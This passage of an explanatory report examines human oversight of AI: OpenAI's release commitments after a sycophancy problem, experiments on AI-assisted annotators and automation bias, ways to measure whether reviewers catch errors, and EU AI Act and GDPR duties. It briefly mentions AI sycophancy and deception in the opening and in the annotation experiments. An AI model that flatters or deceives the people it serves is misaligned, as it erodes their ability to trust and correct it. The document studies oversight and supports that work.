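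OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to an early trial. The promise to block releases matters most, because better testing wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had still overruled the testers. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object or whether anyone outside the product team could stop a release.

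### Whose views the feedback represents

A model can do what its annotators want and still suit other people badly. InstructGPT's training relied on about forty contractors. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that it adopted changes where they didn't. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible.

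This was a much broader group than forty contractors, but broad agreement can hide a minority who object to the same principle every time. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error for the share who hold a view is about three percentage points. If only 50 of those people have ever claimed unemployment benefits, the margin for claimants is about 14 points. The survey covered written principles, so it can't show whether the models follow them. OpenAI also still decided which objections to accept.

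Adding annotators may not cancel out a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push raters in the same direction, so quality checks based on agreement leave the bias in place. For instance, a hundred annotators at the end of a long shift might all favour short letters, while claimants might prefer longer ones that explain how to appeal.

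The benefits agency could ask former claimants to rate drafts for clarity and respect, since they are the best judges of whether a letter makes sense to them. But it shouldn't use their ratings to decide how the law treats severance pay. If a provider combines these ratings with ratings of legal accuracy into one reward, a friendly tone can compensate for a legal error.

### Helping annotators with AI

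One response to the limits of human judgement is to let AI help annotators and to ask them only about cases where the AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried both at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was factually accurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority verdict of several people.

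The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They gave people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62 percent or less. People judged 71.3 percent of these correctly, and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the human verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

They then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Individual raters' results depended on whether the AI's verdict was right.

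| What the rater saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no reliable change |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger as a rater being "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation. Quotations from websites gave raters something to judge for themselves.

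When another group of raters used only the search results and evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Some of them had taken part in the earlier experiments, so practice may account for part of the gain. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all the sentences, and the evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain ones. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A developer that adopts a form of assistance would therefore need to keep checking that it still helps.

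The two 2026 experiments were less encouraging. Xu and colleagues found that sending uncertain questions to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human or AI rater. Even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

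People who received assistance were also less likely to correct the AI. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers with reasons. Others worked on tasks that the AI had split into parts, with many of the parts already filled in. When the AI was wrong, about 36 percent of human verdicts were correct without assistance, compared with 20 to 22 percent with it. Raters who saw three answers also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans, 81.2 percent instead of 89.7 percent. The way the researchers assigned raters to conditions means the study can't prove that assistance caused these differences, but the pattern fits the Google DeepMind result, since both studies showed raters the AI's answers. Neither study tested giving raters evidence without a suggested answer.

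Splitting up a task can help when the parts are independent. Xu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on questions about long passages by 25 points but did not improve accuracy in detecting deception. They suspect that the parts concerned the subject of a conversation and drew attention away from whether the AI was lying.

Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors overlapped less with human errors than with a second model's. Replacing human annotators with another AI could therefore lose corrections that no available model would make.

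### Tasks that annotators can't do alone

Developers increasingly need ratings for work that their annotators couldn't produce themselves. Shi and colleagues conclude that AI assistance must make errors easier to detect without suppressing people's corrections. They suggest that the AI supply evidence, tests or smaller tasks whose answers people can verify.

To find out whether that works, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the annotators but have answers known to someone else. They could collect benefits appeals that experienced referees had decided without a time limit, and keep those that ordinary annotators usually get wrong in ten minutes. They would then train four copies of the same model:

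- one on ratings from annotators without help
- one on ratings from annotators who see the relevant rules and documents, but not the AI's verdict
- one on the AI assistant's ratings alone
- one on the referees' decisions

All four copies would decide new appeals, and a fresh group of annotators would judge the drafts. Human guidance would be working if the second copy made more correct decisions than the first and third, and if the fresh annotators accepted no more of its wrong drafts than of those the model wrote before training. If the third copy did just as well as the second, the annotators would have added nothing. The fourth copy would show how much accuracy was lost because the ratings were imperfect.

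The appeals should include some that the assistant gets wrong with high confidence, because only a person might catch those mistakes. Researchers should also repeat the experiment after the annotators have had months of practice. Even a good result would apply only to tasks that some expert can already do. For work that no expert can do, annotators could check a citation, a calculation or a test result, but nobody could yet confirm that a model trained on those checks had reached the right answer.

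## How the effectiveness of oversight is tested

Large trials can show whether people tend to catch an AI's errors, but an inspector visiting a benefits office needs to know whether its caseworkers catch the errors of the model they use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to find out. The inspector can use a checklist, which costs little but may reveal nothing about how well the oversight works. Or researchers can test the caseworkers on realistic tasks, which is more informative but expensive, and the results may not apply to other offices.

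### What a checklist leaves open

Langer and colleagues turn parts of Article 14 into three sample checklist items. An office could truthfully tick all three even if its caseworkers approved every draft.

| Checklist item | What a "yes" doesn't prove | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows that people tend to trust AI outputs too much | That they reject a wrong draft that looks convincing | Counting the wrong drafts they accept |
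| The overseer has had adequate training on what the system can and can't do | That they can apply the training to a real claim | New claims of the kinds the model gets wrong |
| There is a stop button | That anyone would notice the need to press it, or dare to | An unannounced drill |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, which are easy to build into a checklist. One is that people with the authority to override a system are free to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but were overworked and had little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because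 they feared scrutiny from above.

Another assumption is that overseers share the law's goals. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients whose income records didn't match, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. Many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

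Explanations of a system's outputs don't ensure that people will catch its errors, though an inspector might also give an office credit for them. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong treatment recommendations, accompanied by limited but easily understood explanations, made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate.

Testing the caseworkers themselves would expose such problems, but someone trained in psychology or a related field has to design the test and interpret the results. The office may also have to repeat the test when the provider updates the model or when staff change, and Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would miss an office whose checklist gives a clear but misleading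 result, so an inspector should also test some offices at random.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an office can always argue afterwards that its own arrangement was the best possible. That argument is harder to make if the office has to write down the measure and the pass mark before the test.

### Counting errors before and after review

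Review reduces errors only if the caseworker corrects more drafts than she spoils. Suppose the model writes $N$ drafts, a share $e$ of them wrong, and the caseworker has a hit rate of $h$ and a false override rate of $f$. If the office sends the drafts out unread, it makes $Ne$ errors. If the caseworker reviews them, she misses $Ne(1-h)$ errors and introduces $N(1-e)f$ new ones. Review therefore lowers the total only if

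$$Ne(1-h) + N(1-e)f < Ne$$

which simplifies to the break-even condition $he > f(1-e)$.

If the drafts for 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a caseworker with a hit rate of 60 percent corrects 30 of them and misses 20. If she also wrongly changes 4 percent of the 950 correct drafts, she adds 38 errors, which leaves the office with 58, eight more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. She breaks even at a false override rate of 30/950, or about 3.2 percent.

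This calculation assumes that the office can find out the right answer to each claim and that the caseworker's time costs nothing. It counts a correction only if the new decision is right, so replacing a wrongful denial with the wrong amount still counts as a miss. The office can't use it to predict what will happen when the model improves, because the caseworker may catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

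Suppose a wrongful denial does three times as much harm as an unjustified payment. If the model's 50 errors are all wrongful denials and the caseworker's 38 are all unjustified payments, review reduces the harm from 150 units to 98, and she could wrongly change up to 9.5 percent of the correct drafts before review did more harm than good. If the model's errors are all unjustified payments and the caseworker's are all wrongful denials, review raises the harm from 50 units to 134, and she could wrongly change only about 1.1 percent of the correct drafts before reaching that point. An office should therefore report errors in each direction separately.

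### Skill and readiness to intervene

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory. The theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use its standard measure of the first:

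$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The caseworker in the example has a $d'$ of about 0.25 + 1.75, or 2.0.

Suppose she judges drafts no better than before but intervenes only when she is more certain, so that her false override rate falls to 1 percent. With the same $d'$, her hit rate falls to about 37 percent. She now corrects about 19 errors and adds nine or ten, which leaves about 41 and makes her review useful instead of harmful. If the office instead pressed her to intervene more, until she wrongly changed 20 percent of the correct drafts, her hit rate would rise to 88 percent and the office would make almost 200 errors. These predictions depend on the model's assumption that the evidence for good and bad drafts follows normal curves with equal spread.

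When she intervenes less, the error count falls, but she misses more of the model's errors. If all the model's errors are wrongful denials, the harm would rise from about 98 units to about 103 with the weights used above.

A caseworker can manipulate the hit rate by rejecting every draft, which catches every error. Gan and Gan therefore want tests to record false alarms as well as misses. The false override rate is just as easy to manipulate, since a caseworker who approves everything has a rate of zero.

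### Why override counts mislead

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends in its guide to human oversight that a system record both its own proposal and the person's final decision. An office with such records can count how often its caseworkers change the system's proposals, but it can't tell from that count whether they changed the ones that needed changing.

The caseworker who turned 50 errors into 58 changed 68 drafts, while a perfect reviewer would have changed only the 50 wrong ones. With 68 changes, the office could have made as few as 18 errors, if the caseworker had changed all 50 wrong drafts, or as many as 118, if all 68 changed drafts had already been correct.

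An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says this raises questions about how independent their judgement was. The high rate is a good reason to investigate, but a perfect reviewer would also agree 95 percent of the time with a system that was wrong in 5 percent of cases.

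Targets for overrides would make the figure even less useful. Caseworkers could meet a minimum by rewording letters that needed no changes, and managers could stay under a maximum by discouraging corrections, as some managers did in Poland.

In the example, an examiner who checked only the 68 changed drafts would learn that 30 of the changes were right, but would not find the 20 errors the caseworker missed, which are among the 932 accepted drafts. To estimate how many errors were missed, the examiner needs to decide a random sample of the accepted cases again without seeing the drafts. Successful appeals would not reveal all the missed errors, because some claimants never appeal and few people complain about being paid too much.

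### Planting errors

A tester who plants errors knows in advance which outputs are wrong. AESIA suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. In its example, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official must notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

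The provider supplies the mode for planting errors, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because an error planted in live use could lead to a real one. The guide is not legally binding and does not set a number of errors or a pass mark. An office could therefore follow it with an easy test, such as planting three obvious errors on a day its caseworkers knew about.

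*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for scientific work that also suits benefits claims. The tester first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then introduces a single known error. The tester also records how long the check took and what the checker could consult. At the benefits office, two experts might separately decide a closed claim. If they agree, the tester writes a draft whose only error is counting the severance payment as wages.

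The protocol also compares neutral conditions with an explicit instruction to audit. The office could likewise tell half its caseworkers to review the drafts as usual and the other half to look for mistakes. If the second group catches far more mistakes, an announced test will overstate how many caseworkers catch on an ordinary day.

The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that tests security screeners by adding fictional threats to X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and immediately telling them whether they found each one. A benefits office could similarly test its staff by putting invented claims in the normal queue and blocking the resulting letters. This would go beyond AESIA's advice, and the office would have to be certain that the block worked.

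Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well staff detect the kinds of error planted. A caseworker who has learned to look for severance payments may still miss a wrong date. Staff can also warn each other about a test claim, so the office needs many test claims and should vary the errors in them.

### How many errors to plant

To estimate a proportion $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about

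$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

If a caseworker catches about 80 percent of errors, an office needs to plant 246 errors to measure that hit rate to within 5 percentage points. With only 20, the margin is about 18 points, so a caseworker who caught 16 of them might have a true hit rate between the low 60s and the high 90s in percent. If 5 percent of drafts were wrong, an office that relied on natural errors would need independent decisions on about 4,900 claims to find 246 errors.

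The false override rate needs a smaller margin of error because there are so many correct drafts. Even if the office knew the right answer to all 1,000 claims in the earlier example, the margin around the caseworker's 4 percent would be about 1.2 points, so the office couldn't be confident that her rate was above the break-even rate of 3.2 percent. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 1,475 correct drafts.

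Few offices can plant 246 errors for each caseworker. An office can instead pool results across staff to estimate its overall hit rate, but the formula then understates the uncertainty if a few people handle most of the test claims. Planting errors in a larger share of claims saves time, but people may catch a higher proportion of errors when errors are common than when they are rare.

Gan and Gan recommend testing people both with and without any automated checker they normally use. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 percent when the checker first failed, because its staff had stopped practising. The organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8 percent while its checker worked and 75.0 percent when it first failed. These results are simulated, but they show how a high score while the checker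 works could hide a serious weakness. Gan and Gan therefore also recommend repeating the tests over time and using new cases.

### Measures for audits

A regulator can test auditors by planting faults. It might alter 20 decisions in a copy of an office's records and count how many the auditor finds. The auditor could score well by reporting every suspicious decision, so the regulator should also count false accusations. It should vary the faults between audits, or auditors will learn to look for the ones it usually plants.

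Repeat agreement measures whether a second auditor would reach the same conclusions. When faults are rare, the raw figure can make the auditors look more consistent than they are. Suppose two auditors separately examine 1,000 claims and each marks 50 as wrong, but only 20 claims are on both lists. They agree on 940 claims, or 94 percent, although chance alone would produce agreement of about 90.5 percent. The overlap is more informative because it leaves out the claims that neither auditor marked. Of the 80 claims that at least one of them marked, both marked 20. Auditors can also agree because they conferred or because they share a misunderstanding of the law.

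The regulator can also measure what share of the reported faults the office fixed. An auditor can raise this figure by reporting trivial faults that are easy to fix, and the office can raise it by correcting only the claims in the sample. A better measure would weight each fault by the number of people it affected. The auditor would then test new claims of the same kind and check whether the office had reopened the old ones.

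An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If 1 percent of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without an error would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. At 1,000 claims a month, an error rate below 1 percent could still mean up to 120 wrong decisions a year.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong decision. If the auditor recognises only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to about 1.25 percent. The office can also distort the result by removing difficult cases before the auditor draws the sample.

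A sample without errors is even weaker evidence about small groups. If 2 percent of claims involve severance pay, a sample of 300 contains about six. If those six contain no errors, the failure rate for such claims could still be as high as 39 percent. The EDPS warns that sampling can miss errors affecting particular groups, and recommends representative samples with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The auditor of the benefits office should draw a separate sample of severance claims.

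### Measures for training guidance

For human feedback in training, a provider can measure the annotators' consistency, their accuracy and the behaviour of the model they helped to train.

| Measure | What it can show | How someone could manipulate it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Whether they apply the instructions in the same way | Dropping difficult items, or having annotators follow the same AI suggestion | Keep the difficult items and collect ratings independently |
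| Accuracy on items with known answers | Whether they can recognise a correct draft | Using easy items, or letting annotators learn which items are tests | Have outside experts write new items and mix them in |
| The model's behaviour on unseen cases | Whether the training carried over | Training on the test cases, or choosing cases close to the training data | Have an auditor hold the cases and keep some types of claim out of training |

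Test questions with known answers can reveal mistakes that annotators share, but only if some of the questions cover the rule the annotators get wrong. An annotator could answer 95 percent of a general test correctly and still get every question about severance pay wrong.

Even accurate ratings don't guarantee a good model, so the provider also needs to test the model on claims that annotators never saw. These should include both familiar types of claim and new combinations, such as severance pay together with unused holiday pay. To find out whether training on the ratings made a difference, the provider can give the same claims to a copy of the model saved before that training.

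### When people dispute the right answer

Measuring a hit rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong. The law settles how to treat severance pay, but people may not agree on whether a decision is fair. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring system that considers ten men and ten women and selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is unfair under the provider's standard.

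If the overseer leaves the list unchanged, she may have trusted the system too much, or she may have reasonably judged that a difference of one person means little in groups of ten. It isn't clear that she must follow the provider's definition of fairness, which makes it harder to tell whether automation bias influenced her decision.

An employer could still test for that influence without settling what is fair. It could show similar overseers the same list, telling some that an AI produced it and others that a colleague did. If those told that an AI produced it accept the list more often, the label has affected their judgement.

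## Writing enforceable duties for the people who use and train AI

An employer that ran such a test might learn that its overseers defer to the AI, but it would have broken the law only if some duty covered what the test found. For high-risk systems in the EU, that duty would have to come from Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers what the provider builds, or Article 26, which covers whom the deployer assigns to oversee it.

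### What the provider must build

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it during use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider of the benefits model, for example, could reasonably foresee that an office with a backlog might approve drafts in bulk.

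Under the European Commission's copy of the article, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The wording gives no clear preference. A provider could highlight severance payments on the screen, or put a line in the manual asking caseworkers to look for them. The line costs the provider almost nothing, but a caseworker will probably have forgotten it by her fiftieth draft.

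The article then lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do.

| What overseers must be able to do | What an inspector can test | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Whether the instructions list known faults, and whether readers can then pick out risky claims | How much understanding is "proper" |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Whether the provider warned them | Whether they are still aware of it hours into a shift |
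| Interpret the output correctly | Whether users can explain what a score or draft means | Which interpretation tools are enough |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether a rejected draft stays rejected | Whether people feel free to reject one |
| Intervene, or stop the system | Whether the stop button works | What a "safe state" is for a half-finished claim |

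An inspector could test the override in an afternoon by rejecting ten draft letters for invented claims and checking whether any were still sent. The other abilities are harder to define, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five. A provider accused of giving too little information can always argue that more would have been disproportionate.

### What the deployer must staff

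Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law of July 2026, amended many parts of the Act but did not change the wording of this requirement, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

An inspector can check training by looking at records, and authority by looking at what happens to the drafts a caseworker rejects. For a caseworker with a backlog, the most important phrase is "necessary support", which Article 26 doesn't quantify. The article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so an office might argue that it can set the number of drafts per hour. An inspector could answer that the deployer has this freedom in order to carry out oversight measures, so it can't use it to justify a caseload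 that makes them impossible.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often assume that an organisational chart is enough to document their oversight. A chart can show that somebody holds the post, but not that they have time to do the work.

Other parts of Article 26 are easier to enforce because they depend on events and dates. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Suppose a caseworker reported the severance fault on 3 March and the office was still using the model in May. If the fault counts as a risk under the Act, the dated report and a dated record of the use in May would supply most of the evidence needed to prove a breach.

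The European Commission's page for the article also lists duties to tell claimants when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and to tell workers before an employer introduces one. Public authorities also must not use a system that is missing from the EU's database. An inspector can verify all of these quickly, but none of them requires a caseworker to read the drafts.

### Who answers for automation bias

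Article 14 mentions automation bias but imposes duties only on the provider, which Laux and Ruschemeier criticise in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls its staff's workload, training and working environment.

Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap through their reading of Article 26. They argue that if the legislature thought the bias important enough to name, the competence, training and support that the article requires should include whatever helps staff stay aware of it. They call this reading possible and plausible. A deployer would reply that lawmakers discussed shifting much of the responsibility for oversight to deployers but didn't do so in the final Article 14.

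Laux and Ruschemeier also expect that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement. A pop-up that says "People tend to trust AI too much" might then be enough. An earlier European Parliament opinion asked for safety by design and appropriate training to overcome automation bias, but Article 14 as adopted mentions only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier argue from the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph that providers must take measures that actually make the bias less likely.

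A duty aimed at only one kind of mistake can encourage the opposite one. The provider could protect itself by marking every draft "may be wrong", which would push caseworkers to change more drafts, including correct ones. Those changes would burden the office and the claimants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may have accepted this on purpose so that people would keep making the decisions. That choice is defensible when a caseworker wrongly grants a claim, but much less attractive when she overrides a correct approval.

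### Proving that someone wasn't aware

Courts routinely establish states of mind, as when they decide whether a defendant intended a crime, so the duty isn't unenforceable just because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument that a provider has done enough by issuing a warning, whether or not the warning works. On their reading, automation bias among the overseers could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty, and the Act allows a substantial fine for such a failure.

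A regulator would still have to show that the bias occurred, and one wrongly approved draft is almost never enough, because the caseworker may have misread a date or not known the law. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, and Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting an office's work for a legal case would probably cost too much. Standardised tests could reduce the cost. But psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour, and a court might doubt a new test for automation bias for the same reason.

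They conclude that expert testimony is the most practical route for now. An expert could examine what the overseers had been told and the time stamps on their decisions. If a caseworker approved 60 drafts in half an hour, she spent an average of 30 seconds on each. She can't have read the files in that time, so nobody needs to prove what she was thinking.

The EU's Court of Justice relies heavily on evidence from the parties. In past cases with a lot of scientific uncertainty, it considered the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions. It might therefore give less weight to a provider's own psychologist than to one from a university.

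Even good evidence of bias wouldn't establish who caused it. The provider would blame the caseload and the office would blame the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier find no precise way to divide responsibility between Articles 14 and 26. A legislator could avoid much of this dispute by giving each party a separate duty for the causes it controls. For example, the law could require the provider to test the screen and the office to limit the caseload.

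### The two-person check

Article 14 also contains a rule that a regulator can enforce from records. It applies to remote biometric identification, which includes systems that recognise faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the file has fewer than two signatures, the deployer has broken the rule, and the regulator can prove it without psychological evidence.

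How much the second person adds depends on the word "separately". Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches. If they judge independently, both confirm $0.3 \times 0.3$, or 9 percent. If the second verifier just copies the first half the time, the figure rises to

$$0.3 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.195$$

or 19.5 percent. The inspector should therefore check whether the software hides the first verdict until the second person has entered their own. There is also a price. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of true matches, the pair together lose almost 10 percent of them.

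The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit.

A benefits office could use the same wording without hiring a second caseworker for every claim. The useful part is the condition that no decision takes effect until a named person has done a specified thing. To enforce the general duty on automation bias, by contrast, a regulator must work out how someone's reasoning went wrong.

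### The timetable, the standards and the guidelines

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields, so the 2027 date applies to the benefits model.

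The Omnibus cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay, but the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. A system on the market before the date set for it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. In 2028, a private employer could therefore buy an existing hiring tool to which Article 14 has never applied.

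The standards matter because they shift the burden of proof. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, and the authorities have to prove otherwise. A weak standard on human oversight would therefore be worse for claimants than no standard, since a provider could meet it and leave the regulator to show that the oversight didn't work.

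The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The standard does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 14.

Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, although AESIA and the German engineering association VDE had earlier described a single document combining oversight with logging and transparency. The draft's contents list, which Germany's standards body DIN published in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has headings for reaction time, overload, cases where people can't intervene in real time, the independence of people who check biometric matches, and testing for automation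 bias. The heading on automation bias testing is encouraging because Laux and Ruschemeier had predicted that standards bodies would be reluctant to make tests compulsory. Its value will depend on whether the final text makes the test compulsory and requires a pass mark.

Germany's public comment period ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Under an exceptional rule for AI standards, a draft that does well at this stage can skip the formal vote, leaving the drafters to address the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents this as a temporary way to meet urgent demand. If the oversight standard takes this route, a good objection to the bias test could arrive in time and still not change the version that providers first rely on.

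The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request to the Commission for more openness. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry can capture standard-setting. They still want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, because a fixed list of remedies would go out of date and automation bias isn't the only bias that matters.

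The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover which systems are high-risk, so they don't yet fill the gap. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the draft, involving a person does not remove a system's high-risk status, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Adding a caseworker to a high-risk system therefore doesn't exempt an office from Article 14.

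A system might also avoid the duty on automation bias through an exemption. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including certain tools that support a human assessment, and the provider decides for itself whether its product qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can rely too much on a tool meant only to support them, and that the duty no longer applies once a system is exempt. They propose requiring providers to consider the duty before claiming the exemption.

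### "Solely" and "meaningful"

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the system is high-risk. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nobody has settled how much a person must contribute to a decision, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made it.

The EU's Court of Justice reduced the first difficulty in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. SCHUFA supplied the score, and a lender decided whether to grant the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision is automated if it rests decisively on the automated score, even if the person responsible has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. An office with trained caseworkers and a working reject button could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated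 decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities had been more hopeful in 2021, when they wrote in an opinion that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22.

An office can measure how decisive its drafts are by giving the same borderline claim to 100 caseworkers from several offices, half with a draft that approves it and half with a draft that denies it. If 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second deny the claim, the draft has moved the denial rate by 60 percentage points. This is much better evidence of the drafts' influence than a high rate of agreement with them. A court would still have to decide whether 60 points is "decisive", and the office should repeat the test with other claims before drawing conclusions about its work in general.

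The result would help a regulator more than an individual claimant, who needs evidence about her own file. This could be a time stamp showing that nobody had time to read it, or a letter that repeats the draft's mistake about her severance pay after she had explained it on the phone. The decision may also fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22, which permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with adequate safeguards. A benefits agency is likely to look for such a law.

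Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the other countries with requirements for human involvement that are similar to Article 14 but less specific. Where a law requires "meaningful" involvement, as Colorado's will for reviews of adverse decisions, the drafters have to define the word or leave it to the courts. They could define it with factual tests for the three elements that Green found in such policies. A reviewer understood the output if she can explain what it means and where it tends to fail. She weighed the relevant information if she opened the rest of the file and can point to something in it that supports her decision. She was free to disagree if her office lets rejections of drafts stand.

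The evidence needed to prove a breach varies a good deal between these duties.

| Duty | Evidence that would suggest a breach | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Enable awareness of automation bias (AI Act, Article 14) | No warning in the instructions, or an expert's finding that trained users keep accepting wrong drafts | The deployer's caseload caused it |
| Assign people with the necessary competence and support (AI Act, Article 26) | Missing training records, reinstated drafts, or more drafts than anyone could read | "Necessary" has no figure |
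| No decision based solely on automated processing (GDPR, Article 22) | Decisions that follow the draft whichever way it points | An exception applies |
| Corroborate a dismissal based primarily on a system's output (California, from July 2027) | A personnel file with nothing in it except that output | The manager had other evidence but didn't write it down |
| Meaningful human review on request (Colorado, from January 2027) | A reviewer who saw only the original result, or couldn't change it | The reviewer agreed with the result |

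Most of these defences rely on a missing number or a missing record. A legislator can set the number and require the record in advance, which costs less than having experts argue about them afterwards.

### Duties for the people who train models

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to the annotators, who finished their work before the office bought the model. The EU mainly asks developers to document how they trained a model. Legal 500 reports that providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and that the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must also state the system's expected accuracy, including for specific groups of people.

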